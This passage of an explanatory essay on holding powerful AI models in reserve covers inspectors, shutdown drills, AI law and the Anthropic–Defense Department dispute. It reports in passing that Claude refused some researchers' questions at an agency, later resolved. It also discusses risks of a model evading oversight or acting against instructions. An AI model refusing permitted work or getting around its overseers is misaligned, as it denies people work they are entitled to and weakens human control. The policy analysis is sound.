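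Barnett suggests that governments consider permanent inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission stations staff at every nuclear power plant and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect. NASA's reviewers failed partly because they relied on the project groups' analysis, so inspectors of AI systems would need to run independent tests.

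A resident inspector who sees the logs every week could notice routine use that employees have stopped questioning. Without the power to halt a session, the inspector could report a fast-moving disaster but not stop it. The operator could also weaken the inspection by keeping a model secret or choosing friendlier evaluators. In a real emergency, the inspector might save time by confirming on the spot that the conditions for using the system have been met.

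### Drills without live use

A reserved system left unused for two years may be useless in an emergency, because passwords have expired and the people who knew the procedure have left. An operator can rehearse most of an emergency using a weaker public model in place of the reserved one. In a rehearsal, the key holders unlock a dummy file, responders connect the public model to a copy of a real network, and somebody practises shutting the model down.

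American nuclear forces stay ready in a similar way. The Air Force regularly test-launches unarmed Minuteman missiles from California. The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992, so scientists check the warheads with computer simulations and tests of their parts.

A drill that uses a public model in place of the reserved one can show that collecting the three keys takes four hours, or that nobody knows how to disconnect the system. It might even show that the public model is enough to handle the emergency. But it can't show how the reserved model will behave, and a realistic rehearsal with that model would carry much of the risk of real use. The operator could run a short, isolated test after a major change to the equipment and count it against the yearly budget. If drills didn't count, staff could label ordinary work as practice.

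### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have rules that cover some internal use of AI models. These rules mostly require developers to assess and report risks. None limits how many times a model may be used or restricts a dangerous model to emergencies.

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers the decision to use a model extensively inside the company and the risk that the model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that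 developers must report, as Stix and colleagues note.

A company must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This could give a reserve some legal force, because routine use of a model would break the law if the company's framework let staff use it only in specified emergencies. But the company could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small beside the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its November share sale, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

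As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development. Its voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, lists loss of control among those risks. But the Act mainly governs models that a company puts on the market. Under its preamble, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model kept for the company's own emergencies might therefore be exempt. The Act also excludes systems used only for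 military, defence or national security purposes, which are the purposes for which a government would be most likely to keep a system in reserve.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't require a company to hire an outside auditor, but the state can fine a company that breaks its own published framework. A company that ignored the accord would face only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

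### Contract terms and the Defense Department

A supplier can try to limit a powerful customer by contract. The best recent test is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department used Anthropic's Claude models widely, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, rather than reserving them for emergencies. Its contracts with Anthropic had never included use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, but the department wanted the right to "any lawful use".

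In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to drop Anthropic's limits on using Claude for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital for defence but that current AI was too unreliable for them. By his account, the department had threatened to remove Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

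The department worried mainly that Claude might refuse to work during a military operation and cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That is a reasonable concern about any tool soldiers depend on. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the limits more broadly than Amodei did, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

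The penalties went well beyond ending a contract. On 27 February and 3 March the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

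The government had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no proper hearing and had exceeded its legal powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the official justification was a four-page memo based on the assumption that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery. The government later abandoned that claim.

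On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, but the court also gave weight to the company's ability to change Claude through training and updates. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they held that this law required no bad motive and that the question was therefore "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

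The department may therefore remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, although the September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that no company could maintain safeguards if any limit the department disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed such rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending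 in early December.

Anthropic kept its terms despite heavy pressure, and Michael said in November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". But the terms cover only Anthropic's models. The department can buy from a supplier that accepts any lawful use, which would be another case of substitution. The dispute is also not an example of a contract preventing a forbidden use, since Amodei said the two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of Claude.

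Anthropic cannot access its models once they are delivered, which helped it in the California case but also prevents it from checking how a customer uses them. The supplier of a reserved system could enforce its terms much better by running the model itself and cutting off a customer who broke them. The customer would then depend on the supplier's consent during an emergency, and the Defense Department was unwilling to accept even a weaker form of that dependence.

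### How long a reserve can last

Holding a model in reserve is less useful once other people can download an equally capable one. Anyone with enough hardware can run an *open-weight* model and remove its restrictions, because its developer has published the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December.

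Both estimates are older than Mythos and measure general ability, so the gap in hacking could be quite different. In June, Anthropic forecast that rivals, including those with closed models, would match Mythos within six to twelve months. These figures suggest planning for a reserved system that keeps its advantage for months rather than decades.

More efficient training could shorten that time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in two years an equally capable one would take about 11,000 chips at the slow rate or fewer than 30 at the fast rate, for the same length of training. Because the range is so wide, an operator can't predict when its reserved system will stop being unusually powerful.

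Barnett concludes that governments should stop anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small groups of chips. Preventing training would avoid the problems of locks and hidden copies, but governments would lose whatever help the model could offer in an emergency. Countries would also have to inspect one another, since a ban in one country would not stop developers elsewhere.

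When other developers build equally capable models, an operator's response should depend on why it reserved its own. If it wanted to keep a hacking tool from criminals, withholding the model after they have an equivalent mainly handicaps defenders. If it feared that the model would act against its instructions, the public release of a similar model does not make its own any safer.

The operator could keep only its newest model in reserve and move each older one into daily work as open models catch up. It would always have something stronger for an emergency, but it would have only a few months to learn how each model behaves. Competitive pressure could also make staff declare a model ordinary too early. To guard against this, the operator could commit to moving a model out of reserve only after an outside tester finds that a public one matches it on the ability that made it dangerous.
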